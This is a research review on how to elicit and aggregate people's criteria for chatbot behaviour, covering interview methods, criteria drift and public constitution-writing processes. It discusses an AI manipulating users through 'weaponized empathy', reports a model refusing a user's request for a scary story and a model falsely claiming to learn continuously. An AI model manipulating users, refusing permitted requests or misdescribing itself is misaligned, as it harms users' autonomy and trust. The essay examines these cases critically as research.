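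An AI may also affect people's values without describing them. In the experiment reported in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), brief conversations with any of three commercial models shifted people's reported values toward a more personal focus, mainly because people gave more weight to self-enhancement. The shift had faded by the next task. A small, short-lived effect on one person may not matter much, but it means a questionnaire filled in right after a chat is not a neutral baseline.

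Some participants may also have had no settled view for the AI to get right or wrong. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that conversations with a chatbot can help shape the story a person tells about herself. Someone who changes her answer after reading the AI's reasons may be making up her mind, rather than discovering what she already thought or making a mistake. Yun, Su and Wang worry that if an AI profiles someone during exam stress or a spell of social anxiety, she may come to see a passing state as a permanent trait.

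To help separate insight from persuasion, researchers could change some of the AI's ratings at random, attach equally fluent reasons to them, and see whether participants revised their answers just as readily. They could also ask participants again a month later, when they had forgotten how the reasons were worded.

### "Weaponized empathy"

The researchers warn mainly about what they call *weaponized empathy*, in which an AI uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or steer them. The features that make a chatbot seem understanding, such as its memory and its sense of what a user cares about, also help it work out which arguments will persuade her. An AI could reflect her values perfectly and still act against her interests. Flattery is the crudest form of this manipulation, but describing her values accurately may be more effective, because it gives her a good reason to trust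 what the AI says next.

The researchers acknowledge that people influence one another all the time, but argue that AI is different. They say human motives, such as status or money, are familiar, and people have learned to detect them from faces and voices. A chatbot offers only text, its objectives are hidden in its training, and it has no feelings and no reputation to lose. This contrast is somewhat overdrawn, because human fraudsters also deceive people through text alone, and a company that runs a chatbot does have a reputation to lose. But a fraudster rarely has a month of a victim's confidences to draw on, and can't deceive millions of people at once.

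The study did not test whether anyone can manipulate users in this way. The warning comes partly from worst-case scenarios that participants and researchers sketched in the interviews, and partly from cases like that of the student who doubted his own answer. The researchers write that their study had no hidden objectives, but Day worked from user profiles and conversational goals that participants could not see while chatting. The goals were harmless, though participants could not tell that from the conversation. In a companion study, Yun and colleagues revealed the profiles and goals to 22 of Day's users, and all of them came to see the chatbot differently.

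To reduce the danger, the researchers want chatbots to keep emotional support separate from suggestions and to let users inspect the reasoning behind a reply. They also recommend "friction", such as giving reasons for and against a conclusion, showing uncertainty, and asking users for their own view first. Asking first would have helped the student, who could have explained why he cared about his country's security before the AI told him that he didn't. Showing the reasoning is a less certain remedy, because the reasoning had persuaded him. The researchers note that participants who could read the AI's explanations still couldn't tell whether the explanations served their interests.

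## Methods for drawing criteria out of individuals

Asking users for their own view before showing them an AI's view only helps if they can say what their view is, and often they can't. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Nothing Comes Without Its World* that much of what people value is implicit and takes on a definite meaning only in a particular situation. Two people who both oppose hate speech may disagree about whether "Immigrants are to blame for all our problems" counts, and neither may have had a rule for deciding before reading the sentence. If that is right, researchers have to give people something to respond to rather than simply collect criteria they already have in mind, and what the researchers choose affects which criteria they get.

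### Supplied standards and diaries

In interviews like those by Benk and colleagues, participants respond to a list of standards that the researchers supply. The criteria are therefore sorted by standard and cover subjects that few people would raise themselves, such as audits, but the list steers what people say. Someone who has never thought about a standard may also make up a criterion for it on the spot.

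A misalignment diary instead records incidents from real conversations. Someone still has to work out which criterion each answer failed, and the researchers who kept such diaries often found this difficult. Diaries miss whatever the participant can't see, such as a conversation being sold, and any false statement she believed. They also miss criteria the chatbot always meets. If it never insults anyone, no participant will write about insults, although most users would object to one immediately.

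### Comparing three systems at a time

The *repertory grid* is an interview method from psychology in which people describe things by comparing them. *The quantitative side of the Repertory Grid Technique* (2009) describes two phases. In the first, the participant looks at three items and names a quality that two of them share and the third lacks, usually with its opposite, as in "easy to use" and "hard to use". She repeats this with other sets of three. In the second, she rates every item on each quality she named, often from 1 to 7 or 1 to 9, and the researcher can analyze which qualities go together.

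Suppose the woman with the palpitations asked three chatbots her question. She might say that two asked about her medicines while the third answered immediately, and label the ends of the scale "finds out first" and "jumps to advice". Another user might call the same two chatbots "nosy" and the third "discreet". Naming both ends shows that the two users noticed the same difference but judged it by different criteria.

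In *Mapping Perceptions of Humanness in Speech-Based Intelligent Personal Assistant Interaction* (2019), 21 people talked with a human and two voice assistants and compared them in this way. The researchers sorted the resulting qualities into eight themes, including the partner's knowledge, performance and role, and the personal connection with it. *What Do We See in Them?* (2021) drew word pairs for describing speech agents from comparisons between people and such agents. Both studies predate ChatGPT, and they concern how people perceive a conversation partner, not whether they think it respects their values. Including a human in the comparisons probably also drew attention to the differences between people and machines.

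The grid's main weakness is that people can't name a difference that the examples don't contain. *Exploring the Design Space of Aesthetics with the Repertory Grid Technique* (2020) gives the example of a set of all-black charts, which would lead nobody to mention color. Similarly, if all three chatbots store every conversation, the grid won't reveal that a participant objects to storage. A difference she does name becomes a criterion only if she prefers one end of the scale and cares about the difference.

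### Asking why

*Laddering* is an interview method from market research. As *Influence of personal values and the adoption of analytical tools* (2016) explains, the interviewer keeps asking "Why is that important to you?" to move from a product feature to its consequences and then to a personal value. In an example from Hochschule Nordhausen's *Means end theory and laddering technique*, a cyclist likes a light bicycle because it rolls better and so takes less effort, which the cyclist connects with being physically fit.

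The following example is invented. Two women have the same complaint about a chatbot:

| Step | First woman | Second woman |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | It asked about my medicines after I had listed them | It asked about my medicines after I had listed them |
| Why does that matter? | I can't tell whether its advice took them into account | It was hard for me to tell anyone, and it wasn't listening |
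| Why does that matter? | I would have to ask someone else to check the advice | I felt like a form to be filled in |
| Why does that matter? | I want to decide for myself whom to involve | Nobody should be treated like that |
| Value | Independence | Dignity |

Both women want the chatbot to keep track of what they say, but different changes would satisfy them. The first needs to see which medicines the advice took into account. An apology for the repeated question would not help her, though the second woman might appreciate one.

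According to CGIAR's *User guide to means-end chain analysis*, the interviewer may ask only which option people prefer and why it matters to them. People answer in their own words, so they may raise things the researchers would not have thought of. However, someone who has run out of reasons may invent one to satisfy the interviewer. The answers also become less specific each time the interviewer asks why, and developers cannot test a chatbot for something as general as "dignity". Asking what the chatbot would have to do differently helps to make the answers specific again.

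Published laddering studies have covered related subjects. In *Applying Means–End Chain Theory to Online Buying*, Berisha and Konečnik Ruzzier interviewed ten people about why they disclose personal data online. *How Do Software Professionals Evaluate AI-Generated Code?* (2026) describes a plan to use laddering with programmers. In *LadderTeam* (2026), one language model conducts the interview while another evaluates each question. The interviewing model starts with a multiple-choice question to clarify a vague remark, which saves time but loses some of the advantage of letting people use their own words.

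### Grading outputs, and how criteria drift

The most direct method is to show people real outputs and ask which are acceptable. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* after watching nine people do this. The researchers had built EvalGen, a tool that helps developers check a language model's outputs automatically. The developer approves a list of criteria and grades some outputs as good or bad, and the tool looks for automatic checks that agree with those grades.

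The researchers recruited the participants through Twitter, and all of them had built products that use language models. They had to check how well GPT-3.5 picked out well-known people, companies and other "entities" from 100 tweets. The model was supposed to list up to three entities per tweet, describe each in a sentence and leave out hashtags. Participants thought aloud for up to 40 minutes. Two chose to grade some outputs before setting any criteria. Of the other seven, six started with criteria that the tool suggested, and one wrote a criterion before using the tool's suggestions.

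Grading outputs led participants to add criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output, and to reinterpret criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output with an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether the rule against hashtags allowed that. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

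Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but need to grade outputs to work out their criteria. They report both kinds of change in the same five participants. Some participants wanted to change their earlier grades. One twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so even the grades are an imperfect record of what people thought.

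Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if participants had graded for longer, because people adapt their criteria to the outputs, and a new model or prompt brings new outputs. They compare the process to teachers revising a grading rubric as they read more assignments. The sessions were too short to show whether they are right. Most participants were also working on a task the researchers had set, so some of the drift may have come from figuring out what the task required. Deciding whether "Nike" counted as an entity also didn't involve anyone's deeper values. Someone with firm views about who may know about her health might change her criteria less, or she might discover that she had never thought about how those views apply to a chatbot.

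Some of the same researchers have since built Attune, which scores collections of texts, such as patient records or student essays, without asking for criteria at the start (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026, *Who's Keeping Score?*). A language model compares pairs of texts and gives reasons for preferring one. Attune condenses these reasons into a list of criteria, scores the texts and shows the user the rules that seem to explain the scores. The user can then change the criteria, rules or scores.

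Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune. Five added one or two criteria, and five deleted one to three. An emergency surgeon, for instance, added age after noticing that blood loss is more serious for children than for adults. After this first check, participants rarely returned to the criteria and spent most of their time adjusting the scores and rules.

A good list may have helped these experts settle their criteria early, or it may have discouraged them from looking for more. Some tested the list by adding a criterion, found that none of the texts met it, and concluded that the list was complete. Chopra and colleagues acknowledge that Attune can only find qualities that appear in the texts, so this test is weak evidence that the list was complete. If someone used Attune on chatbot answers, it might detect that some were kind and others curt, but not that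 all of them left out who could read the conversation.

### Criteria from experts, lay users and models

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, separated the criteria people have before they see outputs from those they add afterward. They recruited five dietitians, five math teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant wrote criteria for three chatbot requests, including one in which a woman with Crohn's disease asked for dietary advice. Participants first wrote criteria after reading only the request, then read answers from three models and revised their criteria or added new ones. Five language models went through the same two stages.

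The experts relied on professional knowledge. One dietitian, for example, wanted the chatbot to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users thought more about whether they could understand and use the answer, and asked for plain language, a clear layout and food they could afford. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that lay users emphasize clarity, readability, format and tone. The models' criteria mostly restated the request.

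Their own counts partly support this. The table shows the average number of criteria on two themes, before and after reading the answers:

| Theme | Experts | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understandable answers, nutrition | 0 → 4.2 | 0.6 → 1.8 | 1.2 → 0.4 |
| Visual formatting, nutrition | 0 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.6 | 0.4 → 0.2 |
| Understandable answers, math | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.6 → 1.2 | 2.0 → 0.4 |
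| Visual formatting, math | 0 → 1.8 | 1.0 → 1.6 | 0 → 0.8 |

Lay users wrote criteria about formatting before they had seen an answer, while experts did so only after reading some. Experts then wrote roughly as many formatting criteria as lay users, and in nutrition they wrote more than twice as many on whether an answer was understandable. They also wrote more criteria about tone than lay users did in both fields. Lay users wrote more about content than about presentation. In nutrition, they averaged 5.4 criteria on dietary information before seeing any answers. These averages are rough because each group had only five people per field, but they suggest that the groups differ mainly in what they think of first.

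After reading the answers, both experts and lay users added criteria about things that were missing or wrong. The models' criteria mostly described what the answers already contained. In one case, a model's criterion required answers to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian wanted them to avoid the term. A developer who lets a model write criteria from its own outputs could therefore approve faults in those outputs. The models date from 2024 or earlier and worked from minimal instructions, so newer ones might do better.

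### Learning, reaction or noise

In Szymanski and colleagues' study, the criteria of all three groups became more alike after everyone had read the same answers. Experts who had read well-organized answers, for instance, started asking for features such as bulleted lists. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this change was genuine drift or something like *overfitting*, the machine learning term for matching a set of examples so closely that the result doesn't carry over to new ones.

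A criterion can be genuine even if an output prompted it. One dietitian read an answer that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, and added a criterion ruling out both. She would presumably have objected to them a month earlier if asked, and the answer just reminded her. The experts' requests for bulleted lists are more doubtful, because they might have asked for short paragraphs if they had read answers written that way.

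The relaxed rule about proper nouns is harder to classify. The participants may have realized they had been too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to what GPT-3.5 could manage. This difference matters when values are involved. For example, a user who stops expecting privacy because no chatbot offers it has changed her criterion without learning more about what she values.

The study by Szymanski and colleagues can't separate these explanations. Everyone in a field read the same answers, and no comparison group wrote a second round of criteria without reading any, so some of the additions may have come from having a second try. A better experiment would randomly assign people to read different answers. Criteria that depended on which answers people had read, and changed again with the next set, would be mere reactions to those answers. If people who read different answers arrived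 at similar criteria and still held them weeks later, they would more likely have learned something.

People also rate inconsistently, which can look like drift in their standards. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers rate the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart, without telling them that it would come up again. The average rating rose by 0.44 points on a scale from 0 to 10, which is compatible with no change (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01). Individual ratings were so unstable that a person's rating had to move by about 4.4 points before the researchers could be confident of a real change. The weight that participants gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. These results fit steady standards with noisy ratings about as well as they fit the drift described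 in the title.

There is better evidence of real change over longer periods, at least in how strict people are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analyzed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, a tie or "both are bad". They looked only at models that stayed the same between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1%. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so the change wasn't only due to new voters. In 2024, voters who picked a winner chose the stronger model as often as before, so they had become harder to satisfy without changing which models they preferred.

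This fits a gradual rise in expectations as AI improved. It doesn't look like a reaction to the last thing people saw, because voters who had just seen a strong model were no harsher on the next pair. But the votes don't record reasons, so Chen and colleagues can't tell whether people demanded more or just noticed more flaws, or whether anyone started to apply new criteria.

### Combining the methods

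A careful elicitation would begin with an open question, before participants see any standards or outputs, because they can't forget them afterward. Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts before they see outputs but lay users only afterward, because they see the lay user's role as reacting to outputs. That makes sense for criteria about layout, but for privacy or respect, researchers also need to know what users wanted before the chatbot influenced their expectations.

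The participant could then keep a diary for a week or two and grade a varied set of outputs, including some bad ones. The diary would record failures that matter in her own life, and the outputs would show her failures she hasn't encountered yet. Comparing chatbots in threes would help her put differences into words, as long as the researcher tells her about differences she can't see, such as which company stores conversations. For her most important complaints, the researcher could ask a few "why" questions to find the values at stake, and turn those values back into criteria by asking what the chatbot should have done.

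The researcher should present the supplied standards last, after the participant has named the criteria she thinks of on her own. The standards can then remind her of things she may have missed, such as audits. The researcher should record when each criterion appeared, because a criterion the participant named unprompted is better evidence of what she cares about than one she came up with after reading a definition.

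A few weeks later, she should grade some of the same outputs again, mixed in with new ones. Zhang et al. and Chen et al. both recommend repeating fixed items. Her grades on the old outputs would show how consistent she is, and her grades on the new ones would show whether her criteria carry over. Nobody has yet shown that this combination works better than a single method. It would also take several hours of each participant's time, so a study could probably include only a few dozen people, which is enough to discover criteria but not to estimate how many users share them.

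## Public and group processes for agreeing on criteria

Interviews with a few dozen people can identify criteria, but a developer who trains one chatbot for millions of users needs to know which criteria enough of those users share. Since 2023, researchers and AI companies have put this question to hundreds or thousands of people at a time and reduced the answers to a single list. The same votes can produce different lists, depending on how they are counted.

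### Collective Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method from the AI company Anthropic. A language model compares pairs of answers using a list of written principles, the "constitution", and developers train the chatbot toward the answers the model picks. Developers normally write the list, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write it. The models they trained are long out of date, though the project is still a clear example of every step from public votes to a working chatbot.

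They recruited 1,002 US adults who matched the adult population on age, gender, income and region, but not necessarily on race, which the survey company's tools did not cover. They also screened out people who had not read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because pilot tests without this filter had produced more junk answers. The people screened out may have had different worries.

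Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 seed statements as examples, and participants had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything irrelevant, which left 275 statements. For example, they counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because a constitution can't give a chatbot the ability to report anything.

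Privacy came first in the survey by Benk and colleagues, largely because of what companies do with data. A constitution cannot address that, because it only helps a model choose between answers. The public's final list includes "Choose the response that least invades privacy", but a chatbot could follow that principle perfectly while its owner sold users' conversations.

### Three ways to count the same votes

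Polis places participants on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and looks for clusters of people who vote alike. In this case it found two. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by its *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the estimated probability of agreement in each group $g$:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

The table applies this rule and two others to invented statements, assuming that each group has 100 voters.

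| Statement | Agree, group A | Agree, group B | Total votes | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should suggest seeing a doctor | 62 | 62 | 124 | 0.38 | 62% |
| The AI should never discuss politics | 90 | 40 | 130 | 0.36 | 40% |
| The AI should cite its sources | 95 | 55 | 150 | 0.52 | 55% |

The statement about politics gets more votes than the one about doctors, but its product is lower because group B mostly rejects it. (Adding one imaginary "agree" and one imaginary "disagree" to each group, a common correction for small samples, gives 0.38 and 0.36 again.) If only the less supportive group counts, the statement about doctors comes first, ahead even of the one about sources. Each rule puts the three statements in a different order because the rules differ in how much one reluctant group can lower the rank of a statement that is popular overall.

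Multiplying also gives the groups equal weight whatever their size. The actual groups had 708 and 386 members, so one person's vote in the smaller group moved a score almost twice as far as one in the larger group. (The two groups add up to 1,094 people, which doesn't match the reported 1,002.)

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The formula prevents one large group from outvoting another, but it protects a minority only if its members vote alike often enough to form a cluster. It doesn't protect someone who disagrees with her own group on a single issue that matters greatly to her.

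To set a cutoff, the researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas too. This put the cutoff at 0.723, above the scores of all three invented statements. A product of two probabilities can't be larger than either one, so every statement that passed had at least 72% agreement in both groups. A statement with equal support in both groups needed 85% in each.

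The researchers merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions, producing 75 principles. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the concepts also appeared in Anthropic's constitution. The public's list put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

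Two opposing statements did not pass, one putting the common good before individual rights and the other putting individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. The constitution therefore does not address a question that divided the participants, and something else has to determine how the model handles it.

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public's principles and the other using Anthropic's. The models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). The public's model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a bias test, with a comparatively large difference for disability.

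On a test based on opinion polls, the public's model resembled Americans of every political leaning two to three percentage points less than the other model did. The researchers think this happened because the public's model declined to give an opinion more often. When people want a chatbot to be impartial, following their criteria more closely can make its answers less like their own.

Paid raters also talked to both models at once and chose the answers they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Their choices showed no clear difference in helpfulness. On harm, the models were 22 Elo points apart, which means one would win only about 53% of comparisons. It is unclear which model did better, because the table labels this score "harmfulness" and the text calls it "harmlessness".

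Individual answers are more informative. In one of the prompts they wrote to bring out differences between the models, the researchers asked for a very scary story about death. The model with Anthropic's constitution told one, but the public's model refused, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". Many of the people who agreed that an AI shouldn't be scary were probably thinking of threats, not of ghost stories they had asked for. As in the studies of criteria drift, they might have changed the wording if they had seen its effects. Huang and colleagues suggest showing participants examples of model behavior in future.

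The public's model answered "Absolutely!" to another prompt, about whether it could learn new things, and claimed to be learning continuously. This answer matches a principle that favors signs of learning and improvement but fits poorly with the many principles on honesty. The constitution did not rank its principles. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and that people should have much more say in how to resolve them.

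### Goals from the public, rules from experts

A vote on how a chatbot should behave combines judgments about which outcomes are good with predictions about which behavior will produce them. Suppose someone thinks a chatbot should always give a suicidal user a hotline number. She wants the user to survive and predicts, perhaps wrongly, that the number will help. Another person could want the same outcome but oppose the rule because he doubts that prediction.

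In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) had the public choose objectives for chatbot conversations about mental health. The objectives included outcomes to bring about or avoid and values to respect along the way. Experts then wrote rules for achieving these objectives.

About 300 Americans discussed the subject on Remesh, a platform where people write answers and vote on those of others. GPT-4 turned the statements with the broadest support into draft objectives, seven mental health experts revised them in a two-hour workshop, and about 300 people voted on the result. An objective stayed on the list if more than 75% of voters supported it and support was above 66% in every segment of the population the researchers looked at, such as age groups, religions and political parties. This second condition uses the "lower of the two" rule from the table, extended to many groups:

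$$\alpha_j = \min_i a_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the share of segment $i$ that agrees with statement $j$. The researchers defined the segments in advance, whereas Polis derives its groups from the votes.

Overall support for the final sets of objectives was between 96% and 98%, and at least 92% in every segment. An earlier process that asked people to approve a policy on the same subject had reached 76%. Konya and colleagues suspect that support was higher in the later process because it separated goals from predictions. But the later process also dropped every objective that failed the vote, so the results are only loosely comparable.

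The experts wrote 9 to 27 rules for each of three kinds of conversation and judged whether each rule would help or hurt each objective. A rule's score for an objective is the share of experts who expected it to help minus the share who expected it to hurt. The average score across objectives and rules was 0.35. That could mean, for example, that 35% of the experts expected a benefit and the rest expected no effect, which is plausible for rules that each serve only some of the objectives.

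A language model then graded 65 chatbot answers by how well they followed the rules, giving more weight to rules with higher scores. Its grades correlated strongly (0.84) with experts' judgments of whether the answers served the objectives. This shows that the rules reflect what experts think, but it is weaker evidence that they reflect what the public wants, because some of the hardest value judgments come up only when somebody writes the rules. For example, nearly everyone may agree that a chatbot should keep a distressed user safe and respect her choices. But whether it should urge her to tell her family when she doesn't want to depends partly on which objective matters more, and training in mental health doesn't give experts special authority to decide that for her.

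### Asking what people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject the idea of collecting statements. They cite statements from the Collective Constitutional AI process, including "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice", and argue that two people who vote for the same statement may not share any value.

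Their alternative, *moral graph elicitation*, is to ask people what they pay attention to when making a choice. If you are choosing a restaurant to catch up with a close friend, whether it is open is a practical consideration, but whether it allows an intimate conversation may reflect something you care about for its own sake. Klingefjord and colleagues call a set of considerations of the second kind a "value", although it is closer to a list of criteria because it is specific enough to judge an answer by.

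They tried the method with 500 people who represented the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A GPT-4 interviewer asked what the chatbot should pay attention to in replying and summarized the answers on a "values card", which the participant could edit. When someone offered a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the interviewer asked about real choices in that person's life, which could still lead to a card. In all, 97% of participants ended up with a card.

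Participants then read short stories, also written by GPT-4, about someone who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. To build the moral graph, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one if a majority said yes.

They found the top values with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to a link from a page that is itself well linked. Suppose voters judge value A wiser than B, and D wiser than A. A and D each have one arrow pointing to them, so a simple count would rank them equal. With its usual settings, PageRank gives D 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18, because D was judged wiser than A, which was itself judged wiser than B.

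Klingefjord and colleagues argue that this is better than averaging or looking for consensus, because people in different situations need different values, and someone who has been through an experience may know something that the majority doesn't. In the abortion case, some of the top-ranked values came from women who had sought advice about abortion themselves, although nobody had labeled them experts. The method still relies on majority voting, since a majority decides whether each arrow exists.

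The stories are a weaker point because the researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom, which could lead participants to agree. They acknowledge that the model's biases could affect the graph. Showing some participants the same story in reverse would help reveal how much the results depend on the storytelling. The graph also has only 100 arrows among 85 values, so the position of many values must depend on one or two comparisons.

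Participants liked the process: 89% said it represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. These are good signs for getting people to accept a shared list. Participants were also about as likely to endorse values from a different request (38.3%) as values from the request they had chosen (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values apply widely, but it could also mean that the cards were too general for people to tell which request they belonged to.

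### OpenAI's Model Spec and newer proposals

OpenAI's equivalent of a constitution is the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people by early 2025. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a larger effort that led to changes in the Model Spec.

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English. They reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four answers to each and explained their rankings. They did not read the Spec or vote on principles. Ranking answers avoids the problem with the scary story, because participants could see what they were choosing. But somebody then has to work out which general rule explains thousands of rankings.

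OpenAI first checked how well the existing Spec matched the public's choices. GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%. OpenAI cautions that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than the Spec. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

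OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals: an automated method and having a researcher read the responses. The researcher noticed points the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's internal reviewers then accepted some proposals, postponed some and rejected others. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences. It did not adopt changes that participants had supported on erotica and on political content tailored to particular audiences.

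OpenAI explains that participants gave their individual preferences on specific prompts and may not have considered wider effects such as large-scale political manipulation. That is a fair point about the method, but it doesn't justify leaving the public out of the decision, because OpenAI could have described the risk to participants and asked them again.

OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback. *Living constitutions* (2026) suggests that the public should keep revising an AI's constitution, as volunteers contribute to citizen science, instead of giving input only once before training. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a public platform where AI agents deliberate on people's behalf, each starting from one person's views. The platform isn't designed for setting chatbot criteria. If a developer used it that way, the criteria would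 depend on how well the agents understood the people they represented. That understanding is doubtful, because the AI in *AI and My Values* often misjudged the strength of people's values.

### How far one list can serve everyone

The votes on Polis suggest that a shared list is realistic. Huang and colleagues gave each statement a polarization score, from 0 when everyone votes the same way to 1 when the votes split evenly. The median score was 0.25, which is what a statement would get if 87.5% of voters agreed, 12.5% disagreed and nobody passed. But the voters all lived in one country and were judging general statements.

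In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) tested people in five countries on actual answers. Meta researchers led the project, which also produced Community Alignment, a public dataset of people's choices between chatbot answers. The dataset first appeared in 2025.

The team began with exploratory sessions on Remesh with about 200 people from each of Brazil, France, India, Italy and the United States. It had picked four dimensions from earlier research on which people's values differ. Two were views on gender roles and family, and individualism versus collectivism. The other two came from the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones, and the other from "survival" values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression.

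Participants evaluated answers written to differ on these dimensions, and described a better answer if none suited them. They also wrote their own ideal answers to four more prompts. The researchers coded these answers for the values they expressed and checked for any outside the four dimensions. Inglehart and Welzel's two dimensions stood out, so the main survey concentrated on them. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed other dimensions because their own examples had guided the process.

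The survey company YouGov then recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each country. Every participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast, and chose among four answers to each. Two answers leaned toward opposite ends of a dimension, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Llama 3.3, a Meta model.

People differed widely within each country, but the distributions were similar across countries. This is surprising because Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions are known for describing differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that national differences matter less for a wedding toast than for the survey questions behind those dimensions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. If so, giving each country its own list of criteria would not help much with everyday requests, because people disagree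 within each country.

The 21 language models they tested were far more alike. In English, almost all of their scores fell on the secular and self-expressive side, in a range that included the average preferences of only 41% of people. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may differ.

The survey probably overstates how much people disagree, because its main analysis leaves out every case in which someone chose the default Llama answer. Including that answer would have given people more options at one end of the scale. People chose it 61% of the time in the United States, about half the time in Italy and France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected by chance with four options.

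Leaving these choices out also makes each person's score unreliable. About 14 of a person's 20 prompts concerned the two main dimensions, or roughly seven each. Dropping 61% of them would typically leave an American with about three choices per dimension. Someone with no leaning who picked three times at random would have a 30% chance of scoring above 0.8 or below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of the apparent variety in values must therefore be due to chance. The Community Alignment dataset could help to separate real differences from chance, since half of its 3,603 contributors completed at least 26 conversations.

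The findings on the models affect any process in which people choose among a model's answers, because people can't choose a kind of answer they aren't shown. When Zhang and colleagues had each model write four separate answers to a prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Asking a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. OpenAI took a similar precaution by generating three answers to reflect different opinions and adding one from GPT-4o.

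People who want different answers from a chatbot can still agree on a shared list of criteria, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One user wants comfort that draws on her faith, while another wants a secular reply. Both would presumably vote for "The AI should be respectful", and a chatbot that learned something about each of them could satisfy both. But one list can't satisfy people who want opposite things in the same case, such as those who want limits on what an AI may say and those who see such limits as censorship. A consensus rule tends to leave these questions off the list, and the developer's default then applies. OpenAI expects that no single set of behaviors will ever suit everyone, and offers personalization alongside its defaults.

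### The organizers' influence

The main objection to all of these processes is that the organizers make many of the important choices before anyone votes. *Living constitutions* states that whoever designs the procedure decides who takes part, when to revise the list and how to resolve disagreements. These decisions depend on values, and no public has authorized them.

Much about these projects supports the objection. Anthropic's existing constitution determined how long the public's list could be. OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English, and had its own staff make the final decisions. GPT-4 drafted the objectives in *Chain of Alignment* and wrote the stories behind the moral graph.

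Huang and colleagues reply that somebody has to make such choices and that it is best to make them openly. They list their decisions and have published their data and code so that others can try different rules. At least two people independently made the decisions about splitting and merging statements, then settled any differences. Huang and colleagues also cite Iason Gabriel's argument that people can accept principles they disagree with if the procedure was fair, and they point out that every participant had an equal chance to vote.

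They also think their 21 seed statements probably didn't make a material difference, because participants added so many others. Their published lists cast some doubt on this, since at least nine of the seeds are recognizable among the 75 principles, including ones against torture and against threatening or aggressive answers. Participants also submitted several of the same ideas themselves, so some of these principles would probably have appeared anyway. The organizers' wording influenced the list but didn't determine it, since voters failed to reach consensus on seeds about obeying the user and supporting democracy.

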